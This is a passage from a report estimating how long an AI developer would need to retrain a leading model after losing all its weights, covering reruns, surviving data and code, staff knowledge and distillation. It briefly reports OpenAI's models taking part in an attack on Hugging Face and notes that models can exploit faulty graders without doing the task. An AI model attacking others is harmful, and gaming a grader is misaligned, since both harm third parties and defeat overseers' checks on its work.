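The logs of the old run are probably more valuable. During the first run, nobody knew what the loss curve should look like. If the project lost its weights but kept the record of training loss at every step, engineers could compare the new run with the old one as it went along. A bug like the one that troubled OpenAI would show up as a gap between the two curves, perhaps within hours.

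For this comparison, the project has to repeat the steps in their original order, including any changes it made along the way. While Llama 3.1 405B was training, Meta increased the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages and cut back data it later judged to be poor. Using the final mixture throughout might work just as well, but that would be an untested recipe.

The recipe doesn't stop chips from failing or guarantee exactly the same model, though the differences seem to be small. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) describes a small run that researchers repeated with the same random seed on newer software. The final loss was roughly 3 nats, the unit researchers usually use, and differed by about 0.001 nats between the two runs. DeepSeek has written its training software so that the same calculation always gives the same result,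 down to the last bit. It did this mainly to make faults easier to find, but identical results would also make a repeat easier to check.

These results concern pretraining loss, and the repeated run was tiny. Two models with nearly equal loss could still differ in a particular skill, and reinforcement learning might widen the gap, because each round depends on what the model wrote in the previous one. A project that needed a rare ability, such as finding a certain type of software flaw, would have to test the retrained model for it and might have to repeat part of the post-training.

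A different cluster is a bigger problem. Code that engineers have tuned for one type of chip, memory size and network may run slowly on another cluster or not run at all. New machines are also more likely to be faulty, as the Salamandra team found when it trained on a cluster that had not yet gone into regular service. A project that changes clusters also has to learn again which machines to avoid. On the Solar Open cluster, 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators had to exclude a machine. The estimates in the table therefore apply better to a project that keeps its cluster than to one that has to rent a replacement.

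### Delays before the run can start

Even with chips, code and data ready, a project might not restart training immediately, because it would first need to find out what destroyed its weights and whether the same thing could happen to the new ones.

Training delays at two AI companies in 2026 give some idea of how long losing weights could delay a project. After OpenAI's models took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against weight theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing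 reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

Both companies still had working models, so they had time to be careful. A project with nothing to offer its customers, or with a rival close behind, would be under pressure to start training sooner and finish the security work while it ran. But an attack that had reached every copy of its weights would be a much more serious breach than either company was responding to. A few days to six weeks seems a reasonable guess for the wait before training starts. The project needs the chips for the repeat, so this wait adds directly to the delay.

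### What the risk of failure adds

Most faults are already part of the uptime figure. A few are bad enough to force the project to start over, for example if it finds that a bug has been damaging the model since the first week and no good checkpoint remains. Suppose each attempt takes time T if it succeeds and fails with probability p, and that a failed attempt wastes a fraction f of T before anyone stops it. If the attempts are independent, the expected time is:

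expected time = T + T × f × p ÷ (1 − p)

If one attempt in five fails and staff notice each failure halfway through, the project has an 80% chance of finishing the 93-day run in 93 days, a 16% chance of needing about 140 days and a 4% chance of needing longer. The expected time is 105 days.

The 20% is an assumption, because developers don't publish how many of their large runs they abandon. With a proven recipe on the same cluster, 5% might be more realistic, which gives an expected time of about 95 days. An untested design could have a 50% chance of producing a model that nobody wants. If the developer didn't find out until the end of the run, the expected time would be 186 days.

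After a serious fault, the project can often go back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began instead of starting over. A 20% chance of losing three weeks this way adds only about four days on average. But if a rival is a few months behind, the unlucky cases matter more than the average. In the first example, the project had a one in five chance of needing 140 days or more, not counting reinforcement learning.

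## Code, data and staff knowledge that survive the loss

A 93-day rerun is possible only if the project starts with its data, code and cluster in working order. Preparing these usually costs more than the final computation. If they all survive, the project has to repeat only the last part of developing its model, but it has to rebuild any that are lost before it can train a comparable one.

### Most of the spending comes before the final run

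Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs for its released models. The $5 billion figure is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, and part of it is a projection. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from assumptions about each model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip.

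The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, generated data, models that OpenAI never released, and derisking runs, which test a design before the developer commits to it at full size.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These are rough estimates for only three companies.

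A project that has lost only its weights still has the results of its experiments. At 2024 spending rates, repeating the final training run of every model OpenAI released over about a year would have cost what the company spent on research computing in five weeks. The runs would have taken longer than five weeks, because GPT-4.5 alone needed at least 90 days on Epoch AI's assumptions.

The 10% figure probably understates the cost of repeating the final runs. Some of the research money paid for unreleased models that those runs may have relied on, for example to generate training data, and a total loss would destroy those models too. If OpenAI had to spend a quarter of the other $4.5 billion again, the repeat would cost about $1.6 billion, or a third of the year's total. The 10% figure also overstates the original cost of developing the released models, because it includes some research for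 later models.

Repeating a training run also saves a lot of time. OpenAI worked on GPT-4.5 for about two years, including roughly a year before the run began, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary of OpenAI's podcast that quotes the speakers. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the run itself took three to five and a half months. A project repeating it would skip the year of preparation.

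In an earlier study of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the development cost to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and the rest to energy. A project that lost its weights would still have the research it had paid its staff to do, as long as they stayed or their work was saved.

### The assets and how long they would take to remake

Nobody appears to have published rebuild times for most of these assets. The times below are rough guesses for a large project that lost its weights and one of these assets but kept everything else, including its staff and chips.

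| Asset | What it does | Time to remake |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training data | Supplies the text, code and images for pretraining, without duplicates and junk | Weeks if the raw data and filtering code survive, otherwise 2–6 months |
| Training code | Defines the model and divides its training among thousands of chips | 2–6 months |
| Cluster software | Schedules work, saves checkpoints and finds faulty machines | 2–6 months |
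| Settings and experiment logs | Record what the project tried and what worked | Days to weeks for the main settings, months for the evidence behind them |
| Human preference data | Shows which of several answers people prefer | 1–3 months |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Set tasks for the model and score its attempts | 2–6 months |
| Evaluation suites | Measure what the model can do | Days for public tests, 1–2 months for private ones |

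The cleaned data is probably the largest of these assets. At about 4 bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens behind the larger DeepSeek-V4 model take up about 130 terabytes, roughly 65 times the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights, so a project might keep fewer copies of the data. It could download public web pages again and ask publishers for another copy of any text it had licensed, but some pages would have changed or disappeared. Filtering the text again would be harder if the project had lost its filtering code, because much of the skill lies in deciding what to leave out. Data may also matter more than it used to. In podcast extracts on the web page *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff say that computing power was the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 they became "much more data bound" in some respects.

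Training code is small enough to fit on a laptop, and many engineers have copies, so a project is unlikely to lose all of it. If it did, its staff could adapt public code, such as the code released with Olmo 3, to their own model and cluster. The first version would probably run slowly. *GPT 4.5* reports that early in the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's status tracker showed an estimated training time of something like two years. The estimate fell to "something tangible" as engineers fixed problems and sped up the system. A project that has to rewrite its code may repeat some of that slow start.

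Surviving cluster software would also save time. OpenAI built many tools for telling whether a fault came from the hardware, corrupted data or a mistake in its own code. Without them, a team could still train a model, but it would spend more time finding out why a run had stopped.

The main settings take up very little space and the staff would remember many of them, but they would find it harder to remember the experiments that ruled out the alternatives. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026), the announcement of a model released that April, describes one way to rebuild that evidence. Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating computation to performance, and used it to compare recipes before committing to a large run. A project could do the same in weeks for a few important choices, but checking hundreds of them could take months. It couldn't recreate the lost run's records,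 so it would have no old loss curve to compare with the new one.

Most of the cost of human preference data is labour. Suppose a project needs a million comparisons between answers and each takes ten minutes. That is about 167,000 hours of work, which 1,000 people working 30 hours a week could finish in under six weeks. At $40 an hour it would cost $6.7 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run. Specialists are harder to recruit. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to curate data for the health abilities of Muse Spark, and a developer couldn't find that many doctors quickly.

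A reinforcement-learning environment might consist of software with a bug, the tools the model may use to fix it, and tests that act as the grader. Building 10,000 of these at two working days each would take 500 people eight weeks. Checking them would take longer, because a model can learn to exploit a faulty grader without doing the task.

Some graders are AI models, such as reward models, which learn from human preference data to predict which answer a person would like. A reward model has weights too, so total loss destroys it even though the preference data survives. Developers commonly start a reward model from a pretrained language model, so the project might have to wait for its new base model before it could train the grader. This would add days or weeks after pretraining, unless the project started from an open-weight model instead.

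Replacing data made by people may be getting cheaper. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview with Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues that AI can now do much of the work behind proprietary data, such as conducting surveys and working through case studies. A project that had just lost its models would have to use someone else's for this work. Data that only the lost model could have generated is a separate problem.

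Evaluation suites are easy to overlook because they don't improve the model directly. OpenAI's staff say in *GPT 4.5* that one of their best tests is how well a model predicts the company's internal code, which they know isn't on the internet and so can't have slipped into the training data. That test survives as long as the code does. The lost model's scores matter even more than the tests. If the project loses those scores, it can write new tests but can't run them on the lost model, so it would be hard to tell when the replacement was as good.

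If a project lost several assets at once, different teams could remake them at the same time, so the total delay could be shorter than the sum of the times in the table. But some work would have to wait, because engineers can't properly test a large cluster's software without training code to run on it, and reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model.

### Why knowledge is hard to destroy

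Much of the project's knowledge exists outside any one file. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this knowledge, as a companion to RAND's earlier study of weights. It defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. These range from network design to ways of cleaning data and running the finished model more cheaply. The report draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts in AI research and security.

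Insights are harder to protect from theft than weights, according to the report, because a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers but can't centralise what its staff know. A training recipe may exist in code, internal documents and developers' memories. Copies are stored on engineers' hard drives and in messaging tools, and people pass on the main ideas in conversation.

This suggests that insights are also hard to destroy, since destroying one means getting rid of every copy, including those in people's heads, while a thief needs only one. The report, which is about confidentiality, doesn't make this argument, and it considers whether owners can still reach their own insights only where that affects secrecy. Still, the inference seems sound for simple ideas. Workshop participants said that the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind most language models,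 was compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. An engineer who could explain the idea that briefly could also write it down again after a loss.

The inference is weaker for anything long and detailed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention custom training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, and say that complex insights like these are inherently harder to steal than simple ones. Nobody could reproduce that much code from memory. A team that lost every copy would have to write a new system, though it would help to remember what the old one did and which approaches had failed.

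The project could also replace some lost insights with published alternatives. The report notes that some techniques stay valuable for only a few weeks before other developers discover them or find something better. A method that had given the project an advantage for years would be much harder to replace.

### Projects where few people know the whole

Secrecy makes knowledge easier to lose. The report's main advice for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. This gets stricter at the higher of its five security levels, so fewer people have complete knowledge and the insights exist in fewer places. That helps against theft, but it leaves fewer spare copies to help a project recover.

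Suppose a recipe has 20 parts, no documents survive, and half the staff leave at random. If ten people know each part, the chance that all ten leave is about one in 1,000, and the chance of losing at least one of the 20 parts is about 2%. If only two people know each part, the chance of losing at least one part is more than 99%. In practice, colleagues often leave together, which makes it more likely that everyone who knows a given part will go.

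This example assumes a much worse disaster than losing the weights. If the staff stay, compartmentalisation causes milder problems. Each team can repeat its own part, but only a few people know how the parts fit together, and every team would need those people at once. If managers kept the usual access rules during the recovery, engineers might have to wait for permission to see the code that was causing an error.

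A compartmentalised project may have better records than a company where people settle things in conversation, because teams that can't talk freely have to agree in writing on what each will deliver. Whether those records survive depends on how many copies the security rules allow.

Most companies probably don't work this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many leading developers may already meet the two lowest levels, which involve little disruption, whereas the two highest would change how an organisation works and might need government help. A developer could also protect its weights more strictly than its insights, so that many more people would know how to train the model than could access its weights. The inference that knowledge is hard to destroy is therefore strongest for an ordinary company and weakest for a secret state project, the kind a rival government might most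 want to delay.

### What the staff could rebuild alone

In OpenAI's podcast on GPT-4.5, a team member estimated that five to ten people could now retrain a GPT-4-level model. GPT-4.5 itself took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", as quoted in Deciphr AI's summary. This could suggest that a handful of good engineers are enough to recover from a total loss.

The estimate is plausible, but only for a project whose other assets survive. The five to ten people would have OpenAI's code, data, chips and fault-finding tools. They would also depend on many colleagues not included in that number, such as those who run the data centres and maintain the shared software. The estimate therefore applies to repeating a familiar training process on a working system, and is little help in judging how many people it would take to rebuild that system.

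GPT-4 was also about two years old by then, and OpenAI had since built a system for training a much larger model. But a project that loses its latest model has to repeat a training run at the limit of what its system can do. Repeating the GPT-4.5 run would probably have taken more than ten people, though far fewer than the original hundreds, because the team would already have had the design and the finished code.

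Staff have tacit knowledge, which records don't capture and which has also been important in nuclear weapons design. In a large training run, much of it is the ability to judge whether something is wrong. One speaker in Deciphr AI's summary compares interpreting a run's noisy measurements to "reading tea leaves". *GPT 4.5* quotes a team member as saying that when the run looked very bad, it turned out to be fine probably about half the time. A newcomer might stop a healthy run or let a faulty one continue, and either mistake could waste days.

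Tacit knowledge matters less in a repeat run if engineers can compare the new run with the old logs. It matters most when both the logs and the experienced staff are gone, because new staff would then have to learn from their own failures.

Suppose instead that only the staff, chips and money remain. The staff would know the architecture, the main steps of the training recipe and many of the approaches that failed. They could use public code and data while they rebuilt their own. But they would have to repeat many small experiments to recover exact settings, and build new environments and tests. Four to nine months seems a reasonable guess for how long they would need before a large training run could start.

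### Developers that built or rebuilt a system quickly

New AI companies offer some evidence about what experienced people can rebuild. When researchers leave a large developer to found a new one, they keep what they know but are supposed to leave the code, data and weights behind. For example, the founders of Elon Musk's company xAI included people from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (The Next Web, 2026).

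xAI says it developed Grok-1, its first major model, in four months. It had begun with a 33-billion-parameter prototype that came close to Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard tests with half the training resources. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes the company as saying that it trained Grok-1 from scratch in October 2023, using its own training system on top of JAX and Rust. JAX is a free software library from Google and Rust is a programming language, so xAI wrote much of the system itself but had public tools to build on.

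In xAI's own results, Grok-1 did better than the model behind the free version of ChatGPT but worse than GPT-4, which had come out eight months earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that it was unclear whether anyone independent had checked those results. xAI attributed the gap to the larger amounts of data and computation used for GPT-4. A well-funded team of veterans thus needed about four months to produce a respectable model without its old employers' files, and would have needed longer to match the best models. A project recovering from a loss would have an advantage over xAI in 2023, because its staff would have worked together before and would know which training recipe to repeat.

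By 2026 xAI was in nearly the opposite position, since it had models and chips but was losing its founders. Fortune (2026) reported that nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by mid-March, when he said the company "was not built right first time around" and was rebuilding from the foundations up. The last two had left by the end of the month. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* adds that Musk thought Grok was behind its competitors at coding and wanted it to catch up by the middle of the year. To do so, the company hired two senior people from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

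The departures may have been partly a result of xAI's problems, so they don't show that people matter more than weights. One founder reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance, and SpaceX had bought the company in February. The case shows only that weights and chips don't keep a developer competitive if its managers think the rest of the system is poor.

Meta's rebuild is better evidence of how long such work takes. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg announced a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and that it released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining system, changing the architecture, optimizer and data. It claims that the new recipe matches the ability of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the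 computation. It called Muse Spark competitive in several areas but admitted weaknesses in coding and long tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that an update, Muse Spark 1.1, followed three months later.

A project that lost its training system could probably rebuild it in less than the nine months Meta took to replace its own, because Meta was looking for a better recipe. Much of Meta's work must have gone into finding and testing improvements, which a team rebuilding a recipe it already knew could skip. The nine months also included training Muse Spark and testing its safety before release.

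In other ways, nine months may be too short. Meta lost nothing when it started over. It still had its data centres, its data and the Llama models, and its engineers could consult or reuse old code whenever that was easier than rewriting it. It also had an unusual amount of money. It spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, took charge of the new unit. Meta rebuilt its team at the same time, and Fortune reported that staff felt "whiplashed" by the changes. That may have slowed the work, but new recruits also brought knowledge from elsewhere.

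Meta apparently expected to go on producing training data long after its pretraining system was ready. In March 2026, a month before the release, it created another engineering group to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster", according to Fortune (2026). The new group doesn't show that the data was late, since many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets.

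Both xAI and Meta could also draw on years of published research, which may be less useful to a secret project that had moved well beyond what other developers know. Muse Spark was the first and smallest in a planned series, so its development doesn't show how quickly Meta could have rebuilt a system for the largest training runs. These examples are also a biased sample, since developers that tried to build a system quickly and failed are less likely to announce how long they spent.

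## Rebuilding by distillation from surviving copies, outputs and other models

A project with its recipe intact could train its model again. It might save time by also training the new model on text the old one wrote, or on the outputs of another developer's model. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Recovering from a total loss is harder because the student has to be as good as a teacher that no longer exists.

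### How a student learns from a teacher

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Suppose a text reads "The patient had a fever and a". The teacher might give "cough" 50%, "headache" 25% and "rash" 10%. Ordinary pretraining shows the student only the word that came next in some document. In the most informative kind of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list. The training algorithm reduces this quantity at every position in the text:

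loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

Training a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities usually requires running the teacher during training, but a developer can also calculate the probabilities in advance and store them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, storing them all for a trillion tokens of text would take 200 petabytes. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, at about 6 bytes each, would cut this to 120 terabytes.

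A simpler method, which needs only stored text, is to train the student on the teacher's written answers as if they were ordinary text. Its main weakness is that the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the student sees only the teacher's text in training, but in use has to continue its own, possibly flawed, text. The errors compound over long tasks, such as fixing a large program in a hundred steps.

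On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe it as teacher guidance on text that the student generates. It works as follows:

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates, at every position, which tokens it would have considered likely.
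3. The algorithm adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the gap at each position is Σ q(a) × log(q(a) ÷ p(a)), and *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) sums it over the whole attempt. If a student's proof goes wrong in its third line, the gap will probably be large there, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might only signal that the final answer was wrong.

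On-policy distillation needs a running teacher because the teacher must evaluate each attempt after the student writes it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes less demanding versions that compare the two models only on the token the student chose, or on its few most likely tokens, but these still run the teacher each time. The student must also be reasonably good already. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that weak students drift into nonsense and that a large gap between student and teacher can make training unstable. Its remedy is to generate text from a blend of the two models.

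A project without a teacher model might get some of the same benefit from stored solutions. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one model acts as both a teacher, which is given the problem and a correct solution, and a student, which is given only the problem. If the lost model's correct solutions survived, its successor could train on them in this way, provided it was good enough to understand them.

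### Which sources might survive

The table lists possible sources, roughly from most to least useful for recovering the lost model's abilities.

| Surviving source | What the project could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A complete deployed copy | Copy it back | May be a compressed version |
| Stored probabilities | Train on the teacher's full or shortened lists | Cover only the text the project chose to process |
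| Stored answers and generated data | Train on text | No teacher to correct the student's new mistakes |
| A model that someone distilled from the lost one | Use it as a running teacher, if its weights are available | Usually weaker than the lost model |
| An open-weight model | Use it as a running teacher, or train it further | Usually weaker, and may divide text into different tokens |
| A rival's service | Collect answers and use it as a grader | The rival can hide the reasoning or close the account |

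If even one deployed copy survives, the project can copy the weights back and has no reason to distil them. The copy probably wouldn't include the optimizer's state, but the project could start the optimizer afresh and continue training with little delay. A copy that used fewer bits per weight than the original might have lost some accuracy, but it would still be an excellent teacher model for any repairs.

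Stored answers are the source most likely to survive in quantity. A company that answered a billion requests a day, at an average of 500 tokens each, would produce about 15 trillion tokens a month, nearly as many as Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Much of that text would be repetitive, and privacy rules might have required the company to delete it.

A secret state project with no customers would have far fewer conversations, but it might have kept the attempts its model made during reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The early ones would be poor, but the project would also have their scores and could select the best.

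A project can run an open-weight model as often as it likes and see all its probabilities, which stored text doesn't allow. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities directly is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) pairs each student with a teacher from the same family, which has a compatible vocabulary. To use an outside teacher, a project might have to adopt that model's vocabulary and so depart from its own proven recipe.

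### How much pretraining a teacher can save

The best evidence on distillation in pretraining comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. In simplified form it is:

student loss = teacher loss + M × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

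N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. M depends on the strength of the teacher compared with the student, and the other letters are constants. As the student gets larger and trains on more tokens, the second term shrinks and the student approaches its teacher's performance. Some students in the experiments did better than their teachers, but the formula suggests that a large student trained only to imitate a weaker open-weight model would stop improving at about that model's level.

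A better teacher didn't always produce a better student. Beyond some point, the teacher became too hard for the student to imitate and the student performed worse, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. This should matter less if the student is as large as the lost model, but it could affect a smaller model used as a stopgap.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training uses less than a certain amount of computation, which rises with the student's size, and if a teacher already exists or would be useful for more than one student. With enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation. A project that has lost every teacher therefore gains nothing by training a new one just to distil it into a single student.

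Running the teacher also takes computing power. In their accounting, training a student on a token takes about three times as much computation as running a model of the same size on it, so a teacher as large as the student would add a third to the computation needed. With the same chips and number of tokens, the 93-day run in the earlier example would take 124 days. Distillation would have to reduce the number of tokens by at least a quarter to keep the run to 93 days.

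These experiments were far smaller than a leading developer's training run. Kimi K2 has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments, and Moonshot trained it on 30 times as many tokens as the longest run used. Evidence from larger models is mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite better results from distillation in Google's Gemma and Gemini models, but also a 2024 study that found the opposite. A developer would be unwise to count on distillation to save much pretraining, especially if it has lost its strongest teacher model and has only the text that model generated.

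### What 800,000 answers can carry

Post-training looks much more promising. DeepSeek built a set of 804,745 training samples for its reasoning model R1, about 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. An intermediate version of R1 generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It then fine-tuned open-weight models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen series on the samples, without applying reinforcement learning to those models.

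The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
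| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about ten points of its teacher on all three tests. It did much better than the same base model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead, so for a student of this size, distillation worked better and took less compute.

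DeepSeek's own pipeline is closer to the case of a lost model, because the student was as large as the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's base model on the same samples to produce the next version of R1. By learning from this stored text, the student matched its teacher in mathematics and coding. It scored 78.1 on AIME and 64.6 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 74.0 and 63.5 for the version that generated the reasoning solutions. Selecting only correct solutions may explain the slight improvement.

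The samples average 5,355 tokens and total 4.3 billion, about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model. At the speed of that pretraining run on 2,000 GPUs, one pass through the samples would take about 25 minutes. Even with several passes and careful testing, this stage might take days, compared with weeks for the original reinforcement learning.

However, all the students started from finished base models. Training on the 4.3 billion tokens taught them to use knowledge they mostly had already, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether distillation can replace pretraining. It provides little on long tasks with tools either. R1 wasn't much better than its predecessor at software engineering, because slow tests had kept DeepSeek from using much reinforcement learning in that area.

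### What the disputes of 2026 add

Several American organisations claim that Chinese developers have used distillation to copy abilities from models they didn't own. If so, a project that lost its weights could recover abilities the same way, by training a new model on saved outputs from the lost one or on outputs from another developer's service.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks with many steps). Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A project that lost its reward models along with its other weights could use an outside model in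 the same way.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to a House of Representatives committee that month. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". In the memo, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Arámburo.

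The White House followed in April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, that was more specific about how much ability distillation transfers. Defense One (2026) quotes its claim that the resulting products "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios said the products don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals. This fits the results for R1's students, which came close to their teacher on standard tests but fell further behind elsewhere. In competitive programming, for example, the 32-billion-parameter student had a rating of 1,691, compared with 2,029 for R1.

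DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and neither Moonshot nor MiniMax appears to have publicly answered Anthropic's accusations. Responding to an earlier suspicion, DeepSeek said in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that it hadn't intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. That denial doesn't cover post-training or anything DeepSeek did in 2026. China's embassy in Washington, quoted by Newsday, opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's progress.

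The accusers have an interest in making distillation sound powerful. Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, and says that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends significantly on American models. Nobody has tested this by publishing a comparison between one of the accused companies' models and the same model trained without Claude's answers. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. The companies' models must therefore have got most of their general knowledge from their own pretraining, so the episode, like the models distilled from R1, is evidence about post-training.

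### Where distillation falls short

Stored answers cover only the questions people asked. A company's records might contain millions of answers to everyday coding questions and almost none that show the rare ability that made the model important. If the model had just learned to find a new type of software flaw, it might have used that skill only a few hundred times before the loss. A student model trained on those examples could learn them without learning the general method. The project could look for gaps by comparing the new model's test scores with the old model's, but it couldn't generate more of the old model's answers to fill them.

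The text may also lack the reasoning behind an answer. R1 writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a hard problem, and the models distilled from it were trained on that reasoning. Many commercial services hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the steps behind an answer it had already given. An explanation written afterwards may leave out the false starts and corrections that led to the answer. A project can avoid this problem with its own model if it saved the reasoning as well as the replies.

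Terms of service forbid some of these uses. A state-backed project might ignore them, but the provider could still close its account. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect distillation and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in April 2026 to authorise sanctions for extracting American models. A secret project would also reveal to a rival which skills it wanted to recover, because each question would pass through the rival's servers. Open-weight models are probably safer for such a project, even though they are usually some way behind the best private ones.

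### Which stages become shorter

Distillation from stored text would probably shorten reinforcement learning a good deal and pretraining very little. In the earlier examples, pretraining took 93 days and 1,000 rounds of reinforcement learning took 42, for a total of 135 days. R1's results suggest that stored solutions could replace most of the rounds in mathematics and short coding problems. Long tasks would still need many rounds, because the student has to learn to recover from its own mistakes. If stored solutions replaced between half and three-quarters of the rounds overall, the total would fall to between 104 and 114 days.

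The saving is larger for a model that depends more heavily on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning also took 93 days, the same assumptions would cut the total from 186 days to between 116 and 140. These ranges are guesses, since nobody appears to have rebuilt a leading model this way and published the result.

Stored answers would be even more valuable if the project had also lost its reinforcement-learning environments, which might take two to six months to remake. The project could train the new model on the stored answers while staff rebuilt the environments. For abilities that the answers covered well, it might not have to wait for the environments.

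A project that needed a model sooner could fine-tune an open-weight model on the lost model's stored answers, much as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama. This skips pretraining, so a project with clean records might have a usable model within two to four weeks. The new model would probably be weaker than the lost one, particularly where the open-weight model lacked the necessary knowledge. The project could use it to serve customers or do routine research while using most of its chips to train the full replacement.

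## How far new models depend on earlier ones

A leading developer uses its existing models to write and filter training data, grade answers during reinforcement learning, and do much of the programming. A project that lost all its models would have to train the replacement without this help. The estimates so far mostly leave out the resulting delay, because they treat a model as something that people make from chips, code and data. The length of that delay depends largely on whether the project has saved what the old models produced.

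### Training data outlasts the model that wrote it

Developers in the United States and China train new models partly on text from earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. Moonshot also used model-generated examples for Kimi K2, as did DeepSeek for R1.

A project that saved this text can retrain the lost model without the models that wrote it. Similarly, Anthropic used classification to clean the data for Opus 5, but a project that kept its cleaned data wouldn't need the classifier to retrain the model.

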